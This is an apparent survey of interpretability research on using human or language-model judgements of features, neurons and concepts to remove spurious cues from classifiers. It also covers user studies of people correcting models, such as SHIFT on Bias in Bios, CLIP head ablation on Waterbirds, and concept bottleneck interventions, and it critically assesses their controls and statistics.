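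With retraining, the edited classifier nearly matched one that had learned from balanced data. The researchers later repeated the experiment on a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, and judged 43 of 46 features irrelevant. Removing those features raised worst-group accuracy from 18.2% to only 50.0%, but retraining brought it to 92.9%, compared with a best possible accuracy of 93.1%.

The researchers did the judging themselves, and they report neither the number of judges nor how often the judges agreed. They had built the biased dataset, so they knew that gender was the cue to look for. Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a way to remove unwanted cues that nobody has identified in advance, and testing that claim would require judges who don't know what is wrong with the classifier.

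The random control is also weak. Each autoencoder has thousands of features, and most have no bearing on the task, so switching off a random 55 would probably do nothing. A stricter control would draw the 55 at random from the 67 that the program had already selected. Any such draw would include at least 43 of the 55 that the researchers chose, because 55 + 55 − 67 = 43. Human judgement therefore decided little more than which 12 of the 67 features to leave on. That choice may have mattered a great deal, but the published results don't separate its effect from that of the program's selection.

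*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions whether the task needed a sparse autoencoder. Ten of the 55 chosen features came from the model's first layer, which represents each word without its context. Switching off only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy and 72.3% on the worst group, most of the effect of switching off all 55. Deleting gendered pronouns and titles from the training biographies and training a classifier on an early layer gave 93.7% and 89.2%, slightly better than SHIFT with retraining. On the layer that Marks and colleagues used, the same deletion gave 86.5% accuracy.

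The post seems right to conclude that the dataset is too simple to test SHIFT, not that SHIFT is a bad method. One reader replied that SHIFT can reveal a cue nobody has noticed, whereas deleting words requires knowing which words to delete. The reader also worried that SHIFT may have worked here only because it amounted to deleting gendered words, in which case it could fail wherever word deletion fails.

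### How readable people found the features

Marks and colleagues also asked people to rate the interpretability of features and neurons from 0 to 100. The raters came from an online community of machine learning researchers interested in AI safety. For each component, they saw the same kind of evidence as in SHIFT, wrote a description and gave a rating.

| Components | Neurons | Sparse autoencoder features |
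|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Most influential in a grammar task | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Most influential in the biography task | 36.0 | 81.5 |

The gap is large, and the researchers abandoned a version of SHIFT that used neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. However, they count any single number in the model's intermediate outputs as a neuron, so the result is weak evidence against the kind of neuron that Cammarata and others have since defended.

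A high rating doesn't guarantee a correct description. Raters tended to describe a text's topic and overlook its grammar, so they might write "text about politics" for a feature that responds to plural nouns. Switching off that feature to stop a model from discussing politics would damage its grammar instead.

### Attention heads and neurons in image models

An attention head is a part of a transformer that gathers information from different positions in the input. A model has far fewer heads than neurons, so a person can look at every head that matters. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) describes heads in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. CLIP's summary of a picture is a sum of contributions from its heads and other parts. Each contribution lies in the same space as CLIP's summaries of sentences,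 so people can label a head with sentences.

Their algorithm starts with about 3,500 descriptions of pictures. It finds the description whose direction accounts for the most variation in a head's output across many pictures, subtracts that direction, and repeats. One head's top descriptions were about locations, such as "Photo captured in the Arizona desert" and "Picture taken in Alberta, Canada". Other heads specialised in colours, shapes or counting, though many had no clear role. As a check, the researchers replaced each late head's output with the part that its 60 descriptions could express. Accuracy on ImageNet was 72.8%, compared with 75.3% for the full model. The descriptions therefore preserve most of the information the model needs, but a person who reads only the top few gets much less of it.

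The researchers then read the descriptions and labelled the heads themselves. Without retraining the model, they switched off every head they had labelled as dealing with location, replacing its direct contribution with its average. They tested the model on Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto water and land backgrounds, where models often classify birds by the background. For comparison, they switched off ten random heads in each of five trials and kept the best result.

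| Worst-group accuracy in three versions of CLIP | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Ten random heads off, best of five tries | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Location heads off | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

The random control is hard to beat because it is the best of five random choices. It is necessary because random choices can also improve the model. For ViT-L-14, the improvement over the original is 25.2 points, but the best random choice gained 10 points. The remaining 15.2 points are better evidence that the descriptions helped.

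Lee, Payani and Chau (2024), in *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations*, had crowd workers judge all 2,048 neurons in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50. For each neuron, the researchers cut patches from the three pictures that activated it most. A worker saw a patch marked in its picture and answered one yes-no question, such as whether the patch was on the bird's body. The researchers removed the neurons whose patches mostly got a "no", then retrained the last layer.

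On Waterbirds, they removed 1,034 neurons, and worst-group accuracy rose from 28.4% to 69.0%. On a set of faces where hair colour predicted smiling, they removed 1,871 neurons, over 90% of the layer, and worst-group accuracy rose from 32.6% to 69.5%. Training the original classifier for longer gave only 22.5% and 37.8%, so extra training doesn't explain the improvement. The paper doesn't compare these results with removing the same number of random neurons.

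A third dataset had nine classes of object, and its test pictures had shuffled backgrounds. Removing 407 neurons raised accuracy only from 78.3% to 78.6%. Lee and colleagues attribute this to neurons that are irrelevant to one class but relevant to another. For example, a neuron that responds to fish may be irrelevant to recognising a dog, but the classifier needs it to recognise fish. Retraining the whole model with answers to yes-no questions about saliency maps worked better, raising accuracy on the third dataset to 80.9%. On Waterbirds, this method came close to its best result with answers for only about 10% of the training pictures. Removing neurons worked fully only after workers had judged nearly all the neurons.

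The workers didn't have to discover the fault in any of these classifiers. Whoever wrote the question about whether a patch is on the bird's body had already assumed that the background was the problem. The experiment shows that people can sort neurons once someone has diagnosed the fault. That is useful, but diagnosing the fault from the patches would be a greater achievement.

### Removing concepts and retraining what is left

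A concept bottleneck model is easier to edit because it computes every output from a list of readable concepts. One part scores the concepts in a picture, and a simple layer computes the label from those scores. An expert can correct a concept's score for a single picture, but that doesn't change how the model labels other pictures. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) tested removing concepts permanently, with some of the choices made by people and others by a language model. The models showed their concepts either as patches from training pictures or as short text labels, and each concept was marked to be kept or removed.

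Removal alone can fail in two ways, according to Enouen and Galhotra. A remaining concept may carry some of the information from a removed one, as "reeds" would if someone removed "lake" (an invented example). Or the model may have relied so heavily on the removed concepts that it has little other information to use. Retraining on the same biased pictures could make the first problem worse, because the model can learn to rely more on "reeds".

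They therefore use people's choices a second time, to decide which training pictures should count most. A program records how strongly each picture activates the removed concepts. It then learns to distinguish the real pairings of these activations with the pictures' labels from pairings in which it has shuffled the labels. If η is its estimate of the probability that a pairing is shuffled, the picture gets the weight

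u = η / (1 − η)

A waterbird on a beach is a typical pairing in the biased data, so η might be 0.2 and the weight 0.25. A waterbird on grass looks more like a shuffled pairing, so η might be 0.8 and the weight 4. The retrained model then learns mostly from pictures where the background is misleading. The method also alters some of the typical pictures, for example by adding an image of bamboo to a waterbird on water.

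Worst-group accuracy rose by up to 26% over the original model, a gain that reflects the reweighting and the altered pictures as well as the removal. But the method addresses a problem that disconnecting features alone does not solve, since the classifiers in *FIND* and in Lee and colleagues' experiment were retrained on their original training data after the removal.

### Why a correct description may not give control

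A component can represent a concept that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model's output is y = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂, where a₁ is active whenever a text mentions a woman and a₂ whenever it mentions a hospital. If w₁ is zero, "mentions of women" is an accurate description of the first component, but switching that component off doesn't change y.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in an older language model, GPT-2 XL. They checked whether each neuron activates only when the described concept is present, and whether changing the neuron changes how the model handles that concept. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence scores had high error rates on the first test, and changing the neurons had little or no effect on how the model handled the concepts.

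In *Steering CLIP's Vision Transformer with Sparse Autoencoders*, Joseph and colleagues (2025) found that only about 10 to 15% of the neurons and features they examined could be steered, meaning adjusted to change the model's output in a specific way. A component that is useless for steering may still matter when it is switched off, and vice versa. Even so, someone who picks a component only because its description fits will often find that it does little.

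The successful experiments largely avoided this problem by using components that were already likely to affect the output. The features in *FIND* and the neurons that Lee and colleagues removed feed directly into the final layer. Gandelsman and colleagues worked with the heads in the last four layers, which they had found make most of the direct contribution to the output. In SHIFT, a program discarded every feature with a small estimated effect before anyone read a description. These results therefore provide little evidence about how well people could find influential components from descriptions alone.

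Redundancy is another obstacle. If five features each represent a person's gender, switching off one may change nothing even though the model uses all five. Someone who tests the features one at a time could wrongly conclude that the model uses none of them.

Switching off a component may change the intended behaviour but also damage abilities the model needs for other tasks. Marks and colleagues measured the effect of their edit only on the profession classifier. A classifier that distinguishes professors from nurses works just as well without the features for "he" and for women's names, but a model that has to write biographies needs them. Shan and Mueller (2025) tested for this kind of damage in Gemma-2-9B, although they located the features with automatic methods rather than human judges. Switching off features chosen by attribution reduced the model's race and gender stereotypes about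 professions, and the model could still recognise demographic groups from names. For bias linked to education, features chosen by correlation worked better, so the best way to choose components may depend on the behaviour one wants to change.

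## Automatic rules and language models in place of the annotator

Shan and Mueller let a program choose the features to switch off, so nobody had to read a description. Researchers usually replace the annotator to save labour. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 sparse autoencoders, and one of its tests uses eight pairs of classes. If a person had judged only 20 features for each autoencoder and pair, that test would have taken over 32,000 judgements. A fixed rule also removes disagreement between annotators, because it gives the same answer every time.

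A rule that ignores the feature descriptions, or a language model that reads them, can replace the annotator. With a rule, the experiment no longer tests the explanation, because shuffling the descriptions among the features or replacing them with gibberish wouldn't change the result. It measures whether the autoencoder has separated the concepts, for example by putting gender and profession into different features. This matters because people can't remove gender cleanly without such features, but it doesn't show that anyone could find them by reading their descriptions.

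### SHIFT with a language model as judge

In the original SHIFT, the researchers themselves read about the features that a program had selected and decided which to switch off. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned the procedure into a benchmark. A program ranks the features by their influence on a biased classifier:

I = (d · P)(m₊ − m₋)

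Here d is the feature's direction, P holds the classifier's weights, and m₊ and m₋ are the feature's average activity on texts with and without the concept.

A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then takes the annotator's place. For each top-ranked feature, it is given the words the feature promotes and five texts that strongly activate the feature, and it rates from 0 to 4 how closely the feature relates to concepts such as gender or "nurse". The researchers labelled 60 examples by hand and revised the prompt where the model's ratings differed from theirs. Agreement was then 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for professions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even these moderate figures may be too high, because the researchers seem to have measured agreement on the same examples they used to revise the prompt. The model also tended to rate related features 0, so the researchers counted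 any rating of 1 or more as related.

Scores before and after the judge's filter correlated at r = 0.81. The program may have already picked the right features, which the judge then approved. One result supports this explanation: when the program looked for features that influenced a classifier of the unwanted cue itself, the judge found most of them interpretable. It is also possible that reading the descriptions adds little to automatic selection.

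The correlation can't show whether the judge picks the right features, because it compares whole autoencoders and not individual features. An autoencoder that separates gender well may score well even if a filter discards some of its features at random, so a random filter could also produce a high correlation. Comparing the judge with a random filter that discards the same number of features would show how much the judge's reading contributes.

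The judge may also matter most in unusual cases, even if scores with and without it correlate highly on average. Karvonen and colleagues used a companion score that measures whether switching off one class's features harms the detection of that class and no other. Without the judge, an autoencoder with random, untrained weights did fairly well on this score. The researchers think this was because about 9,000 of its features were active at once, in a model whose activations have only 2,304 dimensions. Scores with and without the judge began to agree only after training had made the features sparser.

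### The removal score without a judge

In *SAEBench*, the researchers kept the SHIFT task but dropped the judge. A program trains one classifier on biased data, such as male professors and female nurses, and another to predict gender. It switches off the features that most influence the gender classifier, usually 20 of them, and tests the biased classifier on balanced data. The spurious correlation removal score is

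S = (A₁ − A₀) / (A* − A₀)

where A₀ is the biased classifier's accuracy before the ablation, A₁ is its accuracy afterwards, and A* is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. The score is the accuracy gained divided by the largest gain possible.

In an invented example, a biased classifier distinguishes attorneys from teachers with 65% accuracy, and a classifier trained directly on profession reaches 95%. If switching off 20 gender features raises the first classifier's accuracy to 83%, the score is (83 − 65) / (95 − 65) = 0.6. If accuracy falls to 62%, the score is −0.1. Dividing by the possible gain makes tasks with different starting points comparable, but magnifies noise when there is little room to improve. With a possible gain of only 5 points, an error of 1 point in A₁, the accuracy after the edit, changes the score by 0.2.

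Karvonen and colleagues dropped the judge to avoid its cost and possible biases. They had already checked the automatically selected features with both human evaluation and a language model, and found that the features were interpretable and matched the intended concepts. That is a reasonable basis for comparing autoencoders. But the program needs gender labels to find the gender features, so the score doesn't measure whether a reader could discover an unknown cue.

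The score is also based on overall accuracy, so it may not reflect a benefit of human judgement. In the original SHIFT experiment, human judgement and selection with balanced data would both have had a removal score of about 0.86, but accuracy on the worst group was 13 points higher with human judgement.

In the 2024 benchmark, the biased classifier for Gemma-2-2B relied mostly on profession, so Karvonen and colleagues switched off profession features to improve its accuracy on gender. On biographies of professors and nurses, doing this with the best autoencoder raised gender accuracy from 64% to 83% and lowered profession accuracy from 86% to 65%. This is a valid test of whether the autoencoder separates gender from profession, but an annotator trying to build a fair classifier of professions would never choose that edit.

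An automatic rule can also complicate comparisons with earlier results. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) tested autoencoders specialised for a narrow subject. A program ranked features by their effect on gender accuracy in balanced data, tried switching off between 1 and 200 of them, and kept the number that gave the best profession accuracy on development data. Worst-group accuracy was 88.5% with the specialised autoencoder and 76.0% with an ordinary one. But the ordinary autoencoder's three accuracies are identical to those Marks and colleagues reported for features chosen by human judgement. If Muhamed and colleagues reused those figures, part of the 12.5-point gain may come from the change in selection method rather than from the specialised autoencoder.

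### A language model that reads 4,096 descriptions

*From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) kept the descriptions and used a language model to read them. The study covers CLIP's attention heads. Each head has a matrix that determines what information it can pass on, and a standard decomposition splits this matrix into 64 directions, each with its own strength. The last four layers have 16 heads each, which gives 4 × 16 × 64 = 4,096 directions.

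A program described each direction with five phrases from a dictionary of over 1.3 million. One description included "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". The researchers considered it impractical to inspect so many descriptions by hand, so they had GPT-5-mini rate from 1 to 5 how strongly each one related to background or location. They set the strength of every direction rated 3 or more to zero, without retraining, and tested the model on the Waterbirds pictures.

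| Version of CLIP | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Same number of random directions removed, average of five runs | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads removed, using the method of Gandelsman and colleagues | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Directions rated 3 or more removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The random control is in effect the same as shuffling the descriptions among the directions, since GPT-5-mini would then give the same ratings to different directions and the researchers would remove a random set of the same size. The 25.5-point gap in worst-group accuracy is therefore good evidence that the content of the descriptions mattered. It doesn't show that people would have chosen the same directions. It also doesn't show that GPT-5-mini could have diagnosed the problem, since the prompt already named background and location.

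The new method's advantage over removing whole heads is less certain. Gentile and colleagues set the heads' output to zero for this comparison. Gandelsman and colleagues had instead replaced the output with its average and reached 72.9% accuracy on the worst group with a CLIP model of the same size, slightly better than the new method.

### Do people and models choose the same components?

Direct comparisons show that a single agreement figure can hide large differences. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) reports that a language model and a panel of three psychologists judged the same 723 candidate features. The model kept 286 and the psychologists kept 138, with 103 in common. The model found 75% of the features that the psychologists accepted, but they had rejected 64% of the features it kept. Someone who switched off every feature the model kept would include 183 that the psychologists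 would have left alone. The researchers concluded that people still needed to check the model's choices, and in their final procedure a psychologist reviews the model's labels.

Agreement on individual answers can also be much higher than agreement on scores. In *C²R* (2026), three annotators and GPT-5-mini used descriptions of 30 features to predict which texts would activate each feature. The model's predictions matched people's 97.3% of the time, but the scores correlated at only 0.74. Each annotator made 450 predictions, or about 15 per feature, so one different answer could move a feature's score by nearly 7 percentage points. If most features score about the same, a few such differences are enough to change their ranking.

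The choice of judging model also affects the results. In *From Input to Output* (2026), automatic ratings of 40 features had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with those of two annotators. When the researchers rescored 250 features with a different judging model, the two models agreed on only about 80% of the pass-or-fail decisions for that score.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) uses a formal test of whether a model can replace an annotator. Three graduate students read descriptions of 100 features and chose which of three sets of texts each one matched. For each student, the test checks whether the model agrees with the other two about as well as that student does, with an allowance because the model is cheaper. The model passed all three comparisons. But all the descriptions came from one method, so the result doesn't show whether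 the model would rank several methods as people do.

### Simulated users

Some researchers use language models to replace all the participants in an experiment. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated a published study with seven models as participants. The original study compared explanations that state a cause with explanations that state what would have changed the output, on a familiar topic (the alcohol limit for driving) and an unfamiliar one (chemical safety). The models rated how helpful the explanations were, made predictions and gave their confidence. Their answers reproduced most of the original conclusions, but the results varied with the model and with whether it could see its earlier answers. The paper distinguishes between reaching the same conclusion about which explanation is better and giving the same ratings.

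Simulated users make large comparisons affordable. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini predict the outputs of text classifiers from concept-based explanations. They ran 24,560 experimental settings for about $7. Two other models produced similar rankings of the explanation methods, and all three put the same method first. However, models trained on similar text may share blind spots, and Poché and colleagues acknowledge they have no proof that people would rank the methods the same way.

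Prior knowledge affected these simulated users too. When GPT-4o-mini was given real class names such as "Surgeon", explanations made no detectable difference, apparently because it could guess the class without them. They helped once the researchers replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0". But people who use explanations normally know the class names, so the version of the task that reveals differences between methods is less like real use.

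Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, compared 14 models with the human results of five studies. They looked at rankings because a model can be wrong about every score and still get the order right. Let μᵢ be people's average result with explanation i, and let εᵢ be the model's average result minus μᵢ. The model is certain to put explanations i and j in the same order as people if

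|εᵢ − εⱼ| < |μᵢ − μⱼ|

In one of the studies, people learned to make predictions about blood alcohol. They were 63.6% accurate after counterfactual explanations (what would have changed the output), 61.4% after causal explanations and 59.0% in the control group. If a model took these people's place and scored 20 points too high in every group, the order would stay the same. But the top two would switch places if the model overestimated accuracy by 3 points more for causal explanations than for counterfactual ones.

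In the study closest to a guided edit, 70 healthcare professionals changed a classifier's training data. One group saw information about the data, another saw explanations of the classifier, and a third saw both. Accuracy after retraining was highest for the group that saw both and lowest for the group that saw only explanations. Fourteen language models did an adapted version of the task. The rankings from 12 of them correlated positively with the human ranking, but only five of the correlations had a 95% confidence interval entirely above zero. To explain this, Kenny and colleagues point to the small differences between the human groups and to the language models' difficulty in interpreting the information and learning from feedback.

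Even a positive correlation means little with three groups, because a random order would correlate positively with the human one half the time and match it exactly one time in six. The confidence intervals also don't account for uncertainty in the human ranking, which might change if the study were repeated with other professionals. Because every group saw some kind of explanation, the study can't show whether a simulated user would detect it if explanations had no benefit.

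### What a valid substitute must show

A substitute for people must rank explanation methods as people do, and it can fail to do so even when it agrees with them on most individual decisions. Suppose people decide whether to keep or remove each of 100 components, and make 60 correct decisions with method A's descriptions and 54 with method B's. A language model makes the same decision as people on 90 of the 100 components with each method. If the model is wrong on all ten disagreements with A and right on all ten with B, it makes 50 correct decisions with A and 64 with B, which reverses the ranking. This could easily happen if B's descriptions were long lists that a model can process and people can't.

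The comparison should include a group without explanations and a group with random ones, because a substitute whose results make every explanation look helpful can't be used to measure usefulness. Even a correct ranking of explanations wouldn't show how much each one helps. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports that some models reproduced the direction of human effects while others exaggerated or distorted their size.

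The substitute must also do the same task as the people it replaces. In the hotel-review experiment, explanations made a difference when people edited the reviews but not when they guessed the classifier's output. So a model that can stand in for people in a prediction task may still be a poor substitute in an editing task.

Researchers would therefore need to run at least one experiment in which people and the model make edits with the same explanations, including some from methods that were not used to tune the model's prompt. Comparing rankings of the methods from two separate groups of people would show how closely human rankings agree, and that level of agreement is a realistic target for the model. The test is stronger with more methods because a chance match is less likely. With five methods, a random ranking has a 1 in 120 chance of matching the human one exactly.

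## Studies of people correcting a model as they use it

People can also correct a model while using it. For example, if a diagnostic program scores a scaly patch of skin as smooth, a dermatologist might correct the score and see whether the diagnosis changes. Studies of such corrections are useful for learning how people reason about a model, but they seldom show how much an explanation helped, because in most of them every participant saw one.

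### Eight engineers debugging CLIP

Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, interviewed eight machine learning researchers and engineers while they debugged CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. A sparse autoencoder split CLIP's activity into components. For each picture, a table ranked the components by their estimated contribution to the score for a label. The estimate was the component's activation times the gradient of the score, the same kind of product used to highlight influential words for the quiz writers. Participants could also read a short description of each component and look at pictures that strongly activate it.

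In one task, words written over a picture misled the model, so that it labelled a banana "zebra", for example. In the other, replacing a man with a woman shifted the model's output toward lower-status jobs. Participants began each task by inspecting the components. Then the researchers gave them sliders that rescaled a component's activation:

a′ = a(1 + m)

Here a is the original activation and m is the slider's setting. Setting m to −1 switches the component off, 0 leaves it unchanged and 1 doubles its activation. If a component is inactive, a is zero, so a′ is zero at every setting. Participants could therefore strengthen or weaken what the model had already detected, but couldn't add anything new.

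| | Misleading text | Gender bias |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the failure | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Identified the responsible component | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Corrected the output | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Average number of attempts | 2.1 | 1.5 |

In three of the 16 successful corrections, the participant had not identified the responsible component. One of them had also missed the problem with the text, and adjusted components until the fourth attempt worked. Another knew that the text was the problem but strengthened the components for bananas and cities, which raised the scores of the right labels without removing the cause of the error. The screen showed the true label of each picture, so anyone could have done this.

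A correct prediction made before an attempt is better evidence of understanding than a successful correction, since the person can't have learned it from the model's response. Six participants made such a prediction. One expected that weakening a component would change the output to "CEO", and it did.

Participants didn't need to understand the slider either. Only one knew that it rescaled a component's activation, while four thought it changed the model's weights. Changing the weights would alter how the model responds to every picture, but the slider affected only the picture on the screen, so someone who made this mistake might wrongly believe they had repaired the model. Labarta and colleagues did not test the corrections on new pictures, although researchers usually do so after removing components permanently. Three participants pointed out that fixing single pictures doesn't show that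 a correction will generalise.

Seven participants switched off or weakened suspicious components, and only two strengthened useful ones. This may be weak evidence of how engineers naturally debug a model, because the table ranked components by their contribution to the wrong label, which drew attention to components to remove.

Before the sliders appeared, two participants said they strongly trusted the explanations because they seemed plausible. Afterwards, six based their trust on how the model had responded to their changes. The sliders may have caused this shift, but participants always used them after inspecting the same pictures, so familiarity with the pictures may also explain it. The gender task always came last, so practice may explain why it took fewer attempts. Labarta and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and add that the failures were easy to spot and everyone succeeded,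 so no tool could do better than another.

The study also had no control group. If engineers given shuffled descriptions and example pictures had also needed about two attempts, the explanations would have contributed little to the corrections.

### What people reveal when they think aloud

Interviews can reveal why people accept a wrong output. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) describes a study in which 11 physicians and three medical students judged a classifier's labels for heartbeats on electrocardiograms. Each participant used LIME's highlights and similar heartbeats from the training data separately, in random order. They then used similar heartbeats together with an editor that let them, for instance, stretch a beat and see whether its label changed.

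| Agreement with the classifier | LIME's highlights | Similar heartbeats | Similar heartbeats and editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| When its label was right | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| When its label was wrong | 73% | 48% | 50% |

With LIME, participants agreed with wrong labels at least as often as with right ones. The recordings may explain why, since seven of the 14 participants leaned toward the correct answer, then looked at the classifier's label and found reasons to accept that instead. One started to call a beat abnormal but changed her mind when she saw the label "normal", remarking that the beat did have a small spike.

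Participants used the editor to test ideas about the classifier, but it did not make them less likely to accept wrong labels. They always used the editor last, so tiredness or practice could have hidden or mimicked an effect.

In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) watched 24 people use mock-ups of explanations for a bird classifier. One version had six menus, each offering two forms of a body part, such as a red or blue wing, giving 2⁶ = 64 possible pictures. In 61 of 72 trials, participants changed one part at a time and restored it before trying the next. This approach covers only six of the 63 altered pictures and can't reveal when two parts matter only in combination.

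Half of the participants found the editable pictures overwhelming, but six used them to clear up a misunderstanding. One changed a bird's colour and watched the bar graph to work out why some of its labels had a line through them. Because the explanations were mock-ups, the study can show how people explore an explanation but not whether what they learn about a classifier is true.

### Choosing where a classifier looks

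*Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024) compared an interactive explanation with a static one. The system, CHM-Corr++, uses a bird classifier that finds the 50 training pictures most similar to a new picture and compares them with it patch by patch. Eighteen people, mostly machine learning students, saw the classifier's label for a bird and five pictures of the species it named, with the matching patches marked. They accepted or rejected the label, which was wrong half the time. In the interactive version, they could also choose which patches the classifier compared and see the resulting label and explanation.

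Over 1,400 decisions, accuracy was 73.6% with the interactive version and 72.7% with the static one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The margin of error on the difference is roughly 6 percentage points, assuming each batch of 20 decisions is independent, but it is probably wider because some participants completed several batches. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

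Accuracy in the interactive version depended on what happened when participants changed the patches:

| Original label | Label after the change | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Stayed the same | 90.8% |
| Right | Became wrong | 75.2% |
| Wrong | Stayed the same | 52.6% |
| Wrong | Changed, but still wrong | 62.1% |
| Wrong | Became right | 65.4% |

People apparently took a stable label as a sign that it was right, which misled them when the classifier was consistently wrong. The breakdown doesn't prove this, because the pictures whose label stayed the same may also have been harder or easier than the others.

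Nguyen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lack of a benefit. Most of the birds were centred in the picture and clearly visible, so the classifier was already comparing useful patches. It also had weaknesses that choosing other patches couldn't fix. The measure may be a further reason, because someone could learn exactly which patches change the label and still not know the bird's species.

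### Correcting concepts in skin diagnosis and blackjack

A concept bottleneck model lets people correct readable concepts instead of patches. Automatic tests had shown that correcting wrong concept scores by program makes these models more accurate. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested whether accuracy also improves when people make the corrections.

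In the first study, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten pictures as malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. They saw the model's diagnosis and its scores for concepts such as "plaque" and "scale", and could change any score with a slider. Half of them also saw saliency maps. The model was right on seven of the ten pictures.

Seven of the 12 experts made a total of 93 corrections across 32 of the 120 cases. Only 14 corrections changed the model's diagnosis, and 12 of those were in the group without saliency maps. The experts who made corrections diagnosed 78.6% of their cases correctly, compared with 78.0% for the others.

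Experts agreed with the model in 78.1% of the cases they corrected and 81.8% of the rest. Furby and colleagues argue that making corrections helped experts match their trust to the model's real accuracy. But the experts chose which cases to correct, and may have picked those where they already doubted the diagnosis. They agreed with the model's original diagnosis in only 65.6% of the corrected cases. The 78.1% is higher because it counts agreement with any diagnosis the model gave, before or after a correction. There were only two possible diagnoses, so whenever a correction changed the model's answer, the expert's diagnosis had to match one of the two answers.

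The second study had 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, who each played 14 games of blackjack with a model recommending moves. Some used a model with 98.9% accuracy and others used one with 81.3%. Some groups saw only the recommended move, while others also saw the concepts behind it, such as the total of the player's cards. Some groups could also correct the concepts. Of the 52 people who could make corrections, 23 did. They made 243 corrections, 29 of which changed the recommended move.

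In this study, agreement with the model was higher on corrected moves than on the rest, 86.7% against 77.1%. On the corrected moves, participants agreed with the original recommendation 76.7% of the time and with the final one 83.3% of the time. Furby and colleagues use agreement as a measure of trust and warn that corrections can lead people to trust the model too much. However, someone who adjusts the concepts until the model recommends the move they already wanted will also agree with it more, without trusting it more.

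People who made corrections were not significantly more accurate than people who didn't. But people again chose for themselves whether to make corrections, so it is fairer to compare everyone who could make corrections with everyone who saw the same concepts but couldn't change them. With the more accurate model and no saliency maps, people who saw the concepts without sliders chose the best move 91.0% of the time. Among people who had sliders, accuracy was 83.8% for those who used them and 86.6% for those who didn't. The groups are small, but there is no sign that being able to make corrections helped.

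Merely seeing the concepts may have improved accuracy, which rose from 84.6% to 91.0% with the more accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with the other. The p-value of 0.042 came from a one-sided test for an improvement. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08.

The corrections usually made the concept scores more accurate but tended to leave the model's own accuracy unchanged or lower it. The main exception was the less accurate blackjack model, which had more wrong concepts to fix. Furby and colleagues suggest that the models weighted concepts differently than people do, so fixing a concept that a dermatologist considers important might not change the diagnosis. The researchers also classed 160 of the 243 changes in blackjack as exploratory rather than real attempts at correction, and people reversed 60. Someone who moves a slider to see what happens may make the model's output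 worse on purpose, in which case an average over all changes underestimates how well people can correct the model.

### Whether the order of errors affects corrections

Seeing a model's errors early could affect how carefully people check its later outputs. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021), people used a video search tool to check whether cooks were following kitchen rules. People who first worked on rules that the tool handled well relied on it too much and made more errors. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do.

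In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) doubted that this result applied to debugging, because the earlier participants chose what to inspect and couldn't correct the tool. They ran two experiments with 713 people in total. Participants saw blurred photographs of people, each with a box that supposedly marked what had led a classifier to detect a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it onto the face. There was no classifier, and the researchers had placed the boxes themselves.

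In the first experiment, 359 people each judged 40 photographs, and 60% of the boxes were correct overall. For one group, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second. For another it fell from 80% to 40%, and for a third it stayed at 60%. In every group, the boxes that participants confirmed or placed covered an average of 75% to 76% of the face.

In the second experiment, 354 people did two sessions and believed that the researchers had updated the classifier in between. In the first session, 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were correct, depending on the group. The second session was the same for everyone, and average coverage was 78% in all three groups.

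Order had some statistically significant effects on the quality of corrections, but they were small and inconsistent. In the first experiment, when the box was wrong, coverage was 70% in the group whose boxes got worse and 67% in the group with a constant share of wrong boxes. In the second, it was 68% in the group whose boxes improved, compared with 69% and 70% in the other groups. Pesenti and colleagues think these differences may be noise.

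The order in which participants saw errors most clearly affected how much they agreed with the original boxes. On difficult photographs with a wrong box, participants' boxes overlapped the original by 19% if they had seen most of the errors early, and by 24% in the other two groups. This difference appeared only within a single session. Order had no detectable effect on participants' ratings of the classifier in either experiment.

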